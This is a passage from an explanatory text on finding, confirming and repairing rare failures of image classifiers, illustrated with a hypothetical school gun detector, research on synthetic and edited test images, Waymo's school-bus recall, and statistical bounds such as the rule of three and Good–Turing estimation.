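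Next, the team has to merge duplicates. AdaVision skips any picture whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with an earlier one, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. This works for near copies, but two pictures that differ only in the angle of a hand may also exceed 0.9, and that angle may cause the failure. A person should check each proposed merge, then group the remaining pictures into failure modes and test the description of each mode on new pictures.

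The team can judge when returns have fallen by counting new failure modes per paid hour and having two groups search separately. Suppose the first group finds 20 modes and the second finds 15, including 10 of the first group's. The second group found half of the first group's modes, so if it also found half of all modes, the total is 30 and the two groups together have missed five. This estimate assumes that every mode is equally easy to find and that the groups think independently. If they tend to miss the same modes, the true total is higher, perhaps much higher. Before ending the search, the team should therefore try a third group with a different background or give the existing testers new rules to contradict.

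## Probing the classifier with generated and edited images

The school's testers can carry a clarinet past a camera, but they need image software to get pictures of snow in June or two pictures of a student that differ only in the jacket.

The second ability is more useful. Suppose the detector raises false alarms on students in camouflage who are pointing clarinets. In real footage the clothes and the pose may always occur together, so nobody can tell which one matters. An image editor can replace the camouflage with a T-shirt without changing anything else. If the alarm stops, the clothing was probably part of the cause and not merely correlated with it.

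Researchers were already testing classifiers with wholly synthetic pictures in 2018. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) trained a generator on digits and faces, then searched its possible outputs for pictures that a classifier would get wrong. Five people voted on what each picture showed. The search succeeded more than 84 per cent of the time, even against classifiers that other researchers had hardened against small changes to pixels.

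### Rendering objects in unfamiliar poses

A 3D model is a digital description of an object's shape and surface, and a renderer is a program that draws it from any angle. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought 3D models of 30 things found near roads, such as a school bus and a traffic light. They rendered each one at random angles and distances on a plain background and gave the pictures to Inception-v3, a well-known ImageNet classifier. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09 per cent of the pictures correctly.

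Poor rendering was not the main cause of the errors. When the objects stood upright at ordinary distances, the classifier got 83 per cent right, compared with 77 per cent of ImageNet's photographs. However, the researchers had chosen their 3D models partly for doing well on this check. When they started from poses that the classifier recognised and changed one setting at a time, a tilt of about 8 degrees or a sideways shift of two pixels was typically enough to cause an error.

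The 3.09 per cent shows that a high test score is little evidence of how a classifier will handle a familiar object in an unfamiliar position. It doesn't estimate how often the classifier would fail on a road, because the random poses included as many upside-down buses as upright ones. Training on strange poses of one 3D model of each object isn't enough to fix the problem. Another network trained this way got only 6.7 per cent wrong for the original 30 objects, but 89.2 per cent wrong for seven new objects from the same classes.

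*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a general tool for such tests. The user chooses objects, settings and what to vary, and the program renders the combinations and records the classifier's answers. In one test, a classifier usually recognised an orange at double size, but not in front of one particular mountain scene. Testing size and background separately would have missed this failure.

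Their best demonstration involves a coffee mug. The classifier did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, and the researchers suspected this was because mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee. They filled the rendered mug with different mixtures of coffee, milk and water and changed nothing else. The classifier's answer stayed the same across all the mixtures at only 20.7 per cent of viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and more milk or water led to answers such as "bucket" and "pill bottle". The experiment took one person less than a day. However, the classifier had recognised this mug only 13.4 per cent of the time in an easy pose on a white background, so its answers may have been unusually easy to change.

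### Generating pictures and describing the failures

A text-to-image model needs only a written prompt, whereas rendering requires a 3D model of everything in the scene. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, began with plain prompts such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and collected the pictures that an ImageNet classifier got wrong. They grouped similar failures and used a captioning program to describe each group. They then used the descriptions as new prompts and measured whether the classifier failed more often on the resulting pictures than on those from the plain prompts. Many slice discovery papers leave out this check on new images.

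| Prompt | All failures | Wrong answer the researchers tracked |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | 0.48% | Bee, 0.0014% |
| A fly on a flower | 4.11% | Bee, 0.72% |
| A crayfish | 0.93% | Chain-link fence, 0.00047% |
| A crayfish in a net | 6.31% | Chain-link fence, 1.73% |

Generating images makes it practical to measure very low failure rates, because the prompt supplies each picture's label. The researchers generated 9.1 million pictures to find 20 Persian cats that the classifier mislabelled as snow leopards. But the generator drew the wrong object about 1.45 per cent of the time, even for unambiguous prompts. That error rate is higher than the classifier's failure rate on plain pictures of flies, so some apparent failures may have been pictures of something else.

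The method also missed a stronger effect of snow on how cats were classified. It found that a green background raised the rate of snow leopard answers to 0.0032 per cent, but when the researchers prompted the generator for cats walking in snow, the rate was 0.016 per cent, five times higher. The generator presumably drew too few cats in snow from the plain prompt for the method to detect the effect. A person might have tested snow first, knowing that snow leopards live in snowy places.

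### Changing one thing in a photograph

Editing a real photograph keeps most of the scene real. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a program writes a caption for a photograph and a language model changes one part of the caption, such as the background or an adjective. An image editor then alters the photograph to match, keeping the rest as close to the original as it can. In one photograph, replacing huskies with schnauzers stopped a classifier from recognising a dog sled.

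Four classifiers were 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points less accurate on edited photographs than on the originals. The photographs came from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers rely heavily on the object's surroundings, and changes to the background had the largest effect.

Bad edits could account for much of the measured drop in accuracy. In one, a typewriter became a stapler but kept the label "space bar". Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited pictures and judged the original label still plausible 95 per cent of the time. If the other 5 per cent were mislabelled, a classifier that is normally 80 per cent accurate could lose up to four points, which would be most of the drop for three of the four classifiers.

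Editors can also change more than the user asked for. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the editor altered the person's apparent gender and added muscles. An engineer who replaces a clarinet with an umbrella should therefore check that the hand has not moved, because the inspector general's account of the Kenwood alert suggests that a slight change of angle could matter.

### Programs that propose and test explanations

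In these methods, a person still chooses what to vary or follows a fixed procedure. Newer systems use a language model to plan the experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SAIA, which receives a classifier and a concept, such as "teddy bear", and can generate and edit pictures and read the classifier's scores. In one run, SAIA concluded that the classifier gave teddy bears higher scores in educational settings. To test this, it generated one set of pictures that should score high if the conclusion was right and another that should score low. The scores didn't match these predictions, and the highest came from pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA revised its explanation. Most runs ended after two to four rounds of testing.

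To test SAIA's explanations, the researchers built 130 classifiers with a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gave lower scores to birds without a beach behind them. A language model compared SAIA's explanations with those of three simpler methods and rated SAIA's closer to the truth about 60 per cent of the time when the dependence was strong. Equally good methods would score 50 per cent, so the improvement is modest.

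Another ten classifiers each depended on two properties. Five gave a high score only when both were present, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both properties for four of these. The other five gave a high score when either property was present, and SAIA found both for only one of them, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A version without the self-check never found both. The result for the second group is more relevant to long-tail failures, because a gun detector, for example, might raise a false alarm for either an umbrella or a clarinet. A team using such a system should run it again after each discovery and tell it to look for something else.

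SAIA also examined widely used models and found that CLIP gave higher scores to teachers in classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. If the second finding is right, YOLOv8 is worse at detecting people who cross elsewhere.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) relies more on human knowledge. An expert arranges the features to test from general to specific, such as the vehicle ahead, then its colour, then blue. An image-editing model changes one feature at a time in pictures the network handled correctly. Another model compares each failing picture with its original and names the difference. The program tests narrower features in the next round.

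One driving network was not supposed to accelerate when a vehicle was close ahead. It failed on some pictures when the image editor changed that vehicle, and later rounds traced failures to blue, green and teal vehicles and to trucks. Teal was not on the expert's list. Changing the background caused no failures in 1,000 pictures. In pictures from NASA's Mars rovers, adding a dust storm, which none of the original pictures contained, made another network miss large rocks.

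The later rounds are important because the comparison includes only failures. When the editor changed the vehicle's colour, blue appeared in 69 per cent of the failing pairs. That would mean little if the editor had also painted the vehicle blue in 69 per cent of the pairs that did not fail. Testing blue separately helps to show whether it makes failure more likely.

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) searches for pictures that are hard to classify rather than for explanations. A language model proposes changes to a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and a filter removes captions that are too improbable as English. An image generator draws the rest, and an object detector discards pictures in which it can't find a dragonfly. The program keeps the change that makes the picture hardest for a test classifier,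 then adds another. Average accuracy across four classifiers was 77.0 per cent after one change, 49.5 per cent after two and 24.0 per cent after three.

These numbers probably exaggerate the weakness. People checked 699 pictures and found 79 that had passed the object detector without containing the object, or about one in seven of those that passed. The classifier usually does badly on a picture with no dragonfly, so the program may favour captions that the generator draws badly. The third change can also produce very strange scenes that a school has no need to test for, such as a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup and surrounded by tiny orbiting planets.

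### A clarinet, an umbrella and a rifle

The same approach can be much simpler for a single suspected failure. Suppose the school's team has a staged photograph of a teacher in camouflage holding a clarinet to the shoulder like a rifle. The team's detector scores the picture 0.88, above its threshold of 0.6. The team keeps the corridor, light and person the same and makes a version for every combination of three objects, two grips and two outfits. The scores are invented.

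| Object | At the shoulder, camouflage | At the shoulder, T-shirt | At the side, camouflage | At the side, T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Clarinet | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Umbrella | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The classifier still raises a false alarm when an umbrella replaces the clarinet, but either lowering the clarinet to the side or changing the camouflage to a T-shirt stops it. Collecting more pictures of clarinets would therefore address the least important of the three factors. The table also shows that the classifier misses a rifle carried at the side by someone in a T-shirt, which scores only 0.50.

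Which changes flip the answer depends on the threshold. At 0.8 the umbrella would also have turned the alarm off, and at 0.4 the T-shirt would not. It is more informative to convert each score back into z, the sum of the evidence for "gun":

z = log(score / (1 − score)).

On this scale, replacing the clarinet with the umbrella subtracts about 1, removing the camouflage subtracts about 2, and lowering the object subtracts about 4. Results from a real detector would be messier. For example, if the camouflage mattered only when the object was at the shoulder, removing it would change z in the first two columns but not in the last two.

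Testing one scene could mislead the team, especially if it chose the scene because the detector raised a false alarm. If the score was borderline, almost any edit might push it below the threshold. The team should therefore repeat the test on perhaps 20 scenes and also try an edit that ought to make no difference, such as changing a poster on the wall. If lowering the object stops 14 of 20 alarms and changing the poster stops three, the grip almost certainly matters.

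### Whether synthetic failures are real

A generated picture may not show what the prompt asked for. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on a large set of objects and attributes. They counted a combination as a failure if an automatic judge found the intended content in less than 80 per cent of 25 pictures. The generator failed on 84.1 per cent of the combinations they explored of an object and one attribute, and a newer model, SDXL Turbo, failed on 72.0 per cent. The researchers linked many failures to combinations scarce in the generator's training data. A generator may therefore be least reliable on the rare pictures that a tester most wants.

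Such pictures, like wrong labels in a test set, are much more common among the apparent errors than in the whole collection, so people should check every apparent error.

A harder objection is that the classifier may be reacting to traces that the software leaves in the picture. Prabhu and colleagues tested this by running photographs through their editor without changing the caption. No classifier's accuracy fell by more than 0.4 points. Sivakumar and colleagues found that plain generated pictures, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", lowered the classifiers' accuracy by no more than 1 per cent. These are good controls, but a large edit may leave more traces than a reconstruction does, and a crowded scene may have more drawing errors than a plain one.

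Other classifiers often fail on the same pictures. Alcorn and colleagues found that two other ImageNet classifiers misclassified 99.9 and 99.4 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, and that an object detector trained on different photographs misclassified 75.5 per cent. Wiles and colleagues found that networks with much larger training sets also misclassified between 39 and 61 per cent of their generated failures. This is evidence that the weaknesses aren't peculiar to one network. But because the classifiers were tested on the same synthetic pictures, they might all be reacting to traces left by the generation process.

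Real photographs are a better test of whether failures on rendered images also occur in the real world. For each object, Leclerc and colleagues chose five rendered scenes that their classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then rebuilt them with real objects in a studio, using a phone app to help match the camera position. The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent they would expect if the renderings were uninformative. Agreement tended to be lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill, so renderings of pistols may also be less reliable.

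Wiles and colleagues searched the web for 30 photographs of each subject. The classifier mistook none of the ordinary flies for bees, but it mistook two of the 30 flies on flowers for bees. It labelled none of the ordinary crayfish as chain-link fences, but it gave that label to four of the 30 crayfish in nets. These results are consistent with flowers and nets contributing to the errors, but the samples are small. If flowers made no difference, both bee errors would still fall in the flower group about 25 per cent of the time. If nets made no difference, all four fence errors would fall in the net group about 6 per cent of the time.

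If the edited pictures suggest that grip is the problem, the school's team can test this better by staging the scenes itself and taking new photographs, just as it would test the description of a slice.

A team that has confirmed a failure still doesn't know how often it will happen. Only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but Wiles and colleagues found blue ones in 9 per cent of a sample of their generated pictures. Judged by that sample, a failure on blue crayfish would have looked about 900 times as common as it was. Suppose the school's detector raises an alarm on 40 per cent of real pictures of students pointing clarinets. If one frame in 10 million shows such a scene, the hypothetical school system will get about 33 false alarms a day from it. If one frame in 10 billion does, it will get about one a month. The team has to estimate that frequency from its own footage, or at least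 get an estimate from staff such as the band teacher.

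## Repairing what was found and estimating what remains

The school's team has a list of confirmed failure modes and a rough frequency for each. It should usually start by repairing the ones with the highest product of frequency and severity. A false alarm that happens 33 times a day comes before one that happens once a month, but a missed pistol may come before both because it is much more severe.

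### Retraining on a failure mode

Suppose the edited and staged pictures have confirmed that the detector mistakes long objects held at the shoulder for rifles. The team photographs 300 more examples, such as clarinets, umbrellas and brooms, varying the people, clothes and corridors. The team also needs new pictures of replica rifles held the same way, or the detector may learn to treat a raised object as evidence against a gun.

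The team adds about 200 of the harmless pictures to the training set and keeps the other 100 for testing. It should split them by person and day, and keep at least one kind of object, perhaps crutches, for testing only. Otherwise it can't tell whether the detector has learned to handle the whole failure mode or just the objects in the new pictures. Alcorn and colleagues' network, for example, had learned to handle only the 3D models it trained on.

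Adding 200 pictures of the failure to a training set of a million barely changes the average loss. Engineers can count each new picture 50 times, which raises their share to about 1 per cent. If they overdo this, the detector may memorise those pictures, which will show up as errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. If wrong labels caused the failure, the team should correct them first, because they would counteract the new pictures.

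The new version then has to pass a regression test, which checks that what worked before still works. Overall accuracy can hide new errors. Suppose the old version made 40 errors on 100,000 test pictures and the new one makes 38. The new version may have corrected 30 errors and introduced 28 others. The team should look at those 28 pictures. If most of them show distant pistols, the new version raises fewer false alarms but misses more guns. Retraining also shifts the scores, so the team has to choose the threshold again before comparing the two versions.

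The held-out pictures from each repair join a permanent regression set. After many rounds, the team will in effect be tuning the detector to that set, so the team should keep adding new pictures.

### Removing one shortcut and exposing another

Repairs can cause new errors in a predictable way. In ImageNet's volleyball pictures, a network can use both the background and another object as shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which the background and another object both correlate with the label. They found on both UrbanCars and ImageNet that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others.

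Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains part of this with a simplified model in which a classifier adds up evidence from the object and from each shortcut. A shortcut that favors the correct label can outweigh another that favors a wrong one. If a repair removes the helpful shortcut, the classifier will misclassify some pictures it used to get right, even if the other shortcut is no stronger than before.

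The invented scores for the clarinet show how this could happen at the school. A clarinet at the shoulder and a rifle at the side both scored 0.88 when the person holding the object wore camouflage. If the team trains the detector to ignore clothing, so that everyone gets the score they would get in a T-shirt, both scores fall to 0.50, below the threshold of 0.6. The detector no longer raises a false alarm for the clarinet, but it also misses the rifle, which it used to catch.

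Alavi also tested this on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. The background matched the type of bird in 95 per cent of the training pictures, and the watermark matched it in 90 per cent. Training on randomised backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Training on randomised watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on pictures where only the background was misleading.

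Both repairs were still worthwhile. Accuracy on the worst group of pictures rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 with the first repair, 85.8 with the second and 98.2 with both. In the simplified model, Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group never falls as repairs cover more shortcuts. But accuracy on other groups can fall sharply. In a test with cats, dogs and eight artificial clues, such as a coloured border, removing four clues cut accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. That network was trained from scratch on pictures with very strong clues, so a drop this large is unlikely in a good commercial detector.

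What the school's team is doing resembles Just Train Twice, a standard method that retrains a network with extra weight on the pictures it got wrong. On UrbanCars, this method closed the accuracy gap caused by the background but widened the gap caused by the second object to 16.4 points.

Mislabelled training pictures can undo a repair. When Alavi put the wrong type of bird in 5 per cent of the edited pictures but kept the original labels, worst-group accuracy after the background repair fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. Developers should therefore check a sample of the edited pictures before training on them.

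Li and colleagues report that their method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces a model's reliance on several shortcuts without this effect. But the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests of such methods mostly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing those can push it towards unknown ones. This gives the school's team a reason to repeat the search for failures after a large repair, as well as running the regression test.

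### Why Waymo's cars kept passing school buses

A repair can also fail because the same visible mistake has several causes. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Texas and Georgia. These taxis are much more complicated than an image classifier, since their software also predicts what other road users will do and decides how to drive.

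Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes began to treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and moved the car on. A regression test with enough school-bus stops could have caught the problem.

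Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It said the changes made them better than human drivers in such situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The Austin school district's lawyer wrote that five violations came after Waymo's November 5 letter about the updates (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, but that can't explain the violations in January. By the middle of that month, the district had counted 24 violations, up from 19 in November (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

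At least one of the January incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12 a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Correcting the software's priorities would not have prevented this error. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers may well be fair, but the district wanted the cars to stop every time.

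The district also tried to help train the cars to stop for its buses, without success, according to the headline of a March 2026 Wired story that Koopman cites. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that Waymo and the district jointly ran tests with school buses to study the lighting on their stop arms. Koopman says nobody yet knows why retraining on an edge case sometimes fails. He suspects that when one network learns the whole task of driving, engineers struggle to work out which new data would correct a bad behavior. That may be part of the explanation, but the known incidents also include a conflict between two software features and a wrong answer from a person, neither of which more pictures of buses would have fixed.

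"Passes stopped school buses" is therefore too broad a description to guide a repair. A school that recorded every false alarm as "mistook an object for a gun" would have the same problem.

### The rule of three

After the repairs, the team needs to know how often the new version still fails. Suppose it runs the detector on n images drawn at random from the deployment distribution and finds no errors. If the chance of an error on each image is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably plausible is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

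(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because log(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small.

If a classifier makes no errors on n test images, the rule of three puts its true error rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives the rule from the fact that a higher error rate would produce an error-free run less than 5 per cent of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million images without an error. If one error turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 4.7 million images instead.

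Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

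A school can measure false alarms with much less work, because it only has to check the frames the detector flags. The hypothetical system with 9,500 cameras produces 3 million frames in just over five minutes. Missed guns are far harder to measure, because real guns hardly ever appear. The team can stage pictures of guns, and 300 without a miss would put the miss rate below about 1 per cent, but only for similar guns and conditions.

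Five minutes of frames from every camera would also be a very bad random sample, because they might come from a quiet Tuesday with no instruments in the corridors. Choosing the 3 million frames at random times over a whole term is much better, but a costume day can still cause hundreds of related errors at once. For failures that depend on the day's events, it makes more sense to count days than frames. Showing that such failures occur on fewer than 1 per cent of school days takes about 300 days without one, or more than one and a half school years.

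The team also needs new images for each test, because it could get a clean run on reused images just by fixing the errors on them. Even with new images, repeated testing can produce a clean run by chance. If the team repaired the classifier after each failed test and every version had an error rate of exactly 3/n, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts. The team should decide in advance how many attempts it will allow and set a stricter limit for each.

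### Failure modes seen exactly once

Counting the errors found doesn't distinguish the earlier detector with 10 failure modes from the one with 100,000. Good–Turing estimation can distinguish them even when the number of modes is unknown. Painsky traces the method to Good and Turing's work on breaking the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

Let f₁ be the number of failure modes that appear exactly once in n images. Then

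chance that the next image shows an unseen failure mode ≈ f₁/n.

To see why, imagine setting aside each image in turn and treating it as the next one to arrive. Its failure mode is missing from the other images only if that mode appears exactly once, which is true for f₁/n of the images.

The algebra gives the same result. A mode with probability pᵢ appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all the modes and dividing by n gives

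expected value of f₁/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is the earlier formula for the residual failure rate with n − 1 in place of n. Lee and Böhme (2024) explain in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample with one fewer image, so the bias shrinks as n grows.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 images from each of the earlier hypothetical detectors, all with a failure rate of 1 per cent.

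| Detector | Modes seen exactly once, on average | Estimated chance of an unseen mode | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 modes, each 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 | 0 in nearly every sample | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 100 families, each 1 in 10,000 | 37 | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| Five equal parts, from 2 common modes to 20,000 rare ones | 65 | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 100,000 modes, each 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1.0% | 0.999% |

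Unseen modes may remain even when the estimate is zero. If they were all extremely rare, their combined probability could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three. Small counts also make the estimate unreliable. If the team saw three modes once each in 3 million images, the estimate would be one in a million, but anything from about 0.2 to 2.9 in a million would be plausible.

The result also depends on how people group the errors. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning is 3/15, or 20 per cent. The true value is 21 per cent. Grouping two of those three single answers together would have reduced the estimate to 1/15, or about 7 per cent.

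If a school's team found 100 errors in 10,000 images, this estimate could range from zero to 1 per cent, depending on how the team grouped the errors. It would get zero by calling them all "mistook an object for a gun" and 1 per cent by treating each image as its own failure mode. For this purpose, two errors belong in the same group if repairing one would also repair the other. The team can test its grouping by training the detector on one image from each group and checking whether it now gets the others right.

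The images also have to be a random sample. Pictures from paid testers can't be used because the testers earn more for finding something new, which makes the estimate too high. Consecutive frames make it too low. If each new object stays in view for ten seconds and causes ten errors, no failure mode appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though every object caused a new kind of failure. The team should use frames from widely separated times.

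The estimate describes the version that the team tested. It applies to the repaired version only if every repair worked completely and none caused a new failure. It is most useful for deciding whether to keep finding and fixing failures. If f₁/n is close to the whole failure rate, as for the detector with 100,000 modes, fixing errors one at a time will achieve very little. To decide whether to release a repaired version, the team needs to count its errors on a fresh random sample.

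### Blind-spot mass

Good–Turing counts only failures that are completely new. A classifier may also do badly on kinds of input that it has seen once or twice in training. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose measuring how much of the deployment distribution has too few examples. They divide all possible inputs into "states", such as "umbrella, camera 12, evening", and define

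Bₙ(τ) = Σ P(x) over all states x with Nₙ(x) < τ,

where P(x) is how often state x occurs in use, Nₙ(x) is the number of examples of it among n, and τ is the minimum number of examples that the team wants. With τ = 1, this is the chance of meeting a state with no examples at all, which Good–Turing estimates.

The researchers' main result is that B is about 0.95 at τ = 5 in two unrelated fields. One dataset has 1,674 short recordings from motion sensors worn during 12 activities. The other has 275 hospital admissions, which the researchers sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. They conclude that large blind spots are a general property of machine learning in use.

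This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. In the hospital data, 0.949 means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that fewer than five admissions shared. That is unsurprising with so few patients and so many possible diagnoses, and a larger sample would change the figure. The wearables result came from dividing the activities finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. Putting 95 per cent of 1,674 recordings into states with at most four each requires nearly 400 states. The figure rises as the division gets finer, so the close match between the two datasets means little.

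The calculation also leaves out unseen states. Although the paper presents the method as an application of Good–Turing, Pal and colleagues replaced P(x) with each state's share of the sample. An unseen state therefore has zero probability, so B at τ = 1 is always zero. At τ = 5 this hardly matters, because Good–Turing would add only the states with exactly five examples.

Having few examples of a state doesn't mean that a classifier fails on it. The paper's "accuracy ceiling" is

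accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered states + B × accuracy on the others,

which is true of any classifier and sets no limit unless someone measures the last term. If a gun detector makes one error per million frames and B is 0.95, its error rate on the poorly covered states can be at most about 1.05 in a million. The experiments included no image classifier and did not establish that accuracy was lower on the poorly covered states.

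Blind-spot mass is still a sensible way to plan data collection. A school's team can tag a random sample of frames by camera, time of day and type of object, list the common states with few training pictures, and photograph those first. Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each state by the harm an error would do, which would move distant pistols up the list. The team shouldn't report the total blind-spot mass as a failure rate in a safety case.

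### Deploy, restrict, abstain or review

The team can now compare its estimate with what the school will accept. Suppose the school will tolerate one false police call a month across the whole system, counting each falsely flagged frame as one call. At 821 million frames a day, a detector whose alerts went straight to the police could raise at most one false alarm per 25 billion frames. Deploying it that way would require an upper bound on its false alarm rate below that limit, and a similarly tested limit on missed guns. Three million frames without a false alarm are far too few to establish the first bound.

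Another option is to narrow the conditions of use. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating at times when students were getting on and off buses, and NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios reports that Waymo refused to suspend service. A school could similarly turn off alerts from the band room or, on costume days, send alerts only to staff in the building.

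Narrowing works if the failures are concentrated in conditions that someone can recognise without the classifier, from a clock, a calendar or a camera number. A rule such as "turn off when someone is holding a clarinet" would need a second classifier, which would have its own failures. Narrowing also reduces coverage, because a camera that is turned off can't detect a gun. The team also has to re-estimate the failure rate using only frames from the remaining conditions.

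Abstention works only if the detector abstains on the images it would get wrong. Koopman considers this a huge technical challenge for self-driving cars, because machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases. The team can test its abstention rule on the failures that its paid searchers found. A rule that abstains on only 50 of 250 confident mistakes offers little protection. Having the detector also abstain on images far from the training data may catch some of the rest.

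Conformal prediction lets a classifier abstain, with a mathematical guarantee. The classifier returns a set of labels, and when the set contains both "gun" and "not a gun", the image goes to a person. Engineers use separate labelled images to calibrate the sets, so that the correct label is included with, say, 99.9 per cent probability. The guarantee holds only if those images are representative of the ones in use, and only on average across all images. If one image in 10,000 showed a clarinet, the classifier could label every clarinet "gun", without sending any to a person, and still meet the guarantee. Pal and colleagues similarly warn that errors can be concentrated in states with few examples.

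Human review is probably the best protection against false alarms. If reviewers stopped 99 per cent of them, the detector could raise one false alarm per 250 million frames and still meet the limit of one police call a month. At one per million frames, reviewers would have to check 821 alarms a day, which would take just under seven hours at 30 seconds each, and about eight false alarms a day would still reach the police.

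Koopman lists four things that have to go right when a driverless car relies on a remote assistant. The car has to request help when it needs it, the assistant has to understand the situation, there has to be enough time and control to act, and the assistant's mistakes have to be rare, because the car can't correct them. In Austin on January 12, the car sent a good question, but the assistant gave the wrong answer.

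The same conditions apply to a school. If a clarinet looks like a rifle in a single frame, a reviewer who sees ten seconds of video may still recognise it. The reviewer's decision also has to reach everyone who saw the alert, which the cancellation at Kenwood did not. Reviewers who see hundreds of thousands of false alarms for every real gun may start dismissing everything. The school can check for this by mixing staged pictures of guns into the alerts and counting how many the reviewers dismiss, with a safeguard that stops the pictures from reaching the police.

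Reviewing alerts doesn't help when the detector misses a gun, though a lower threshold would send more possible guns to reviewers. It would be sensible for a school to use the detector only where tests have gone well, set a fairly low threshold, have trained people check every alert, and keep the other precautions it would take without a detector.

### Updating the estimate after release

Monitoring after release adds to n, the number of random frames checked. If a version had no errors on 3 million random frames before release and none on another 27 million afterwards, the upper bound on its error rate falls from one in a million to one in 10 million. The team can add the counts together only if the detector and the conditions of use have stayed the same. It should also record how many failure modes it has seen exactly once. If that number keeps rising almost in proportion to n, there are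 many rare failure modes, and new ones will keep appearing at much the same rate.

Staff can find false alarms by checking alerts, but a missed gun triggers no alert, so the school should regularly carry a replica past the cameras, with the same precautions as in the paid search. The school can also compare the embeddings of recent frames with those from before release. A large difference might come from a new uniform, a moved camera or a season missing from the original sample, and would be a reason to label a new random sample.

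Much of this evidence has to be gathered again after the detector is updated. Waymo's faulty release reached most of its cars in mid-September 2025, and its monitoring found the first known incident on September 22. The corrected software did not reach every car until November 17, and in the meantime the cars received 12 citations for passing school buses. A school should install an update on a few cameras first and keep the old version ready, so it can switch back the same day.

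Monitoring also needs a denominator, such as time in use, to turn counts of incidents into rates. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's repair had worked, and said that most of the incidents came after the company had finished installing it (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The later incidents are good evidence that the repair did not end the problem, but not that the rate stayed the same, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the period since the repair was almost a year.

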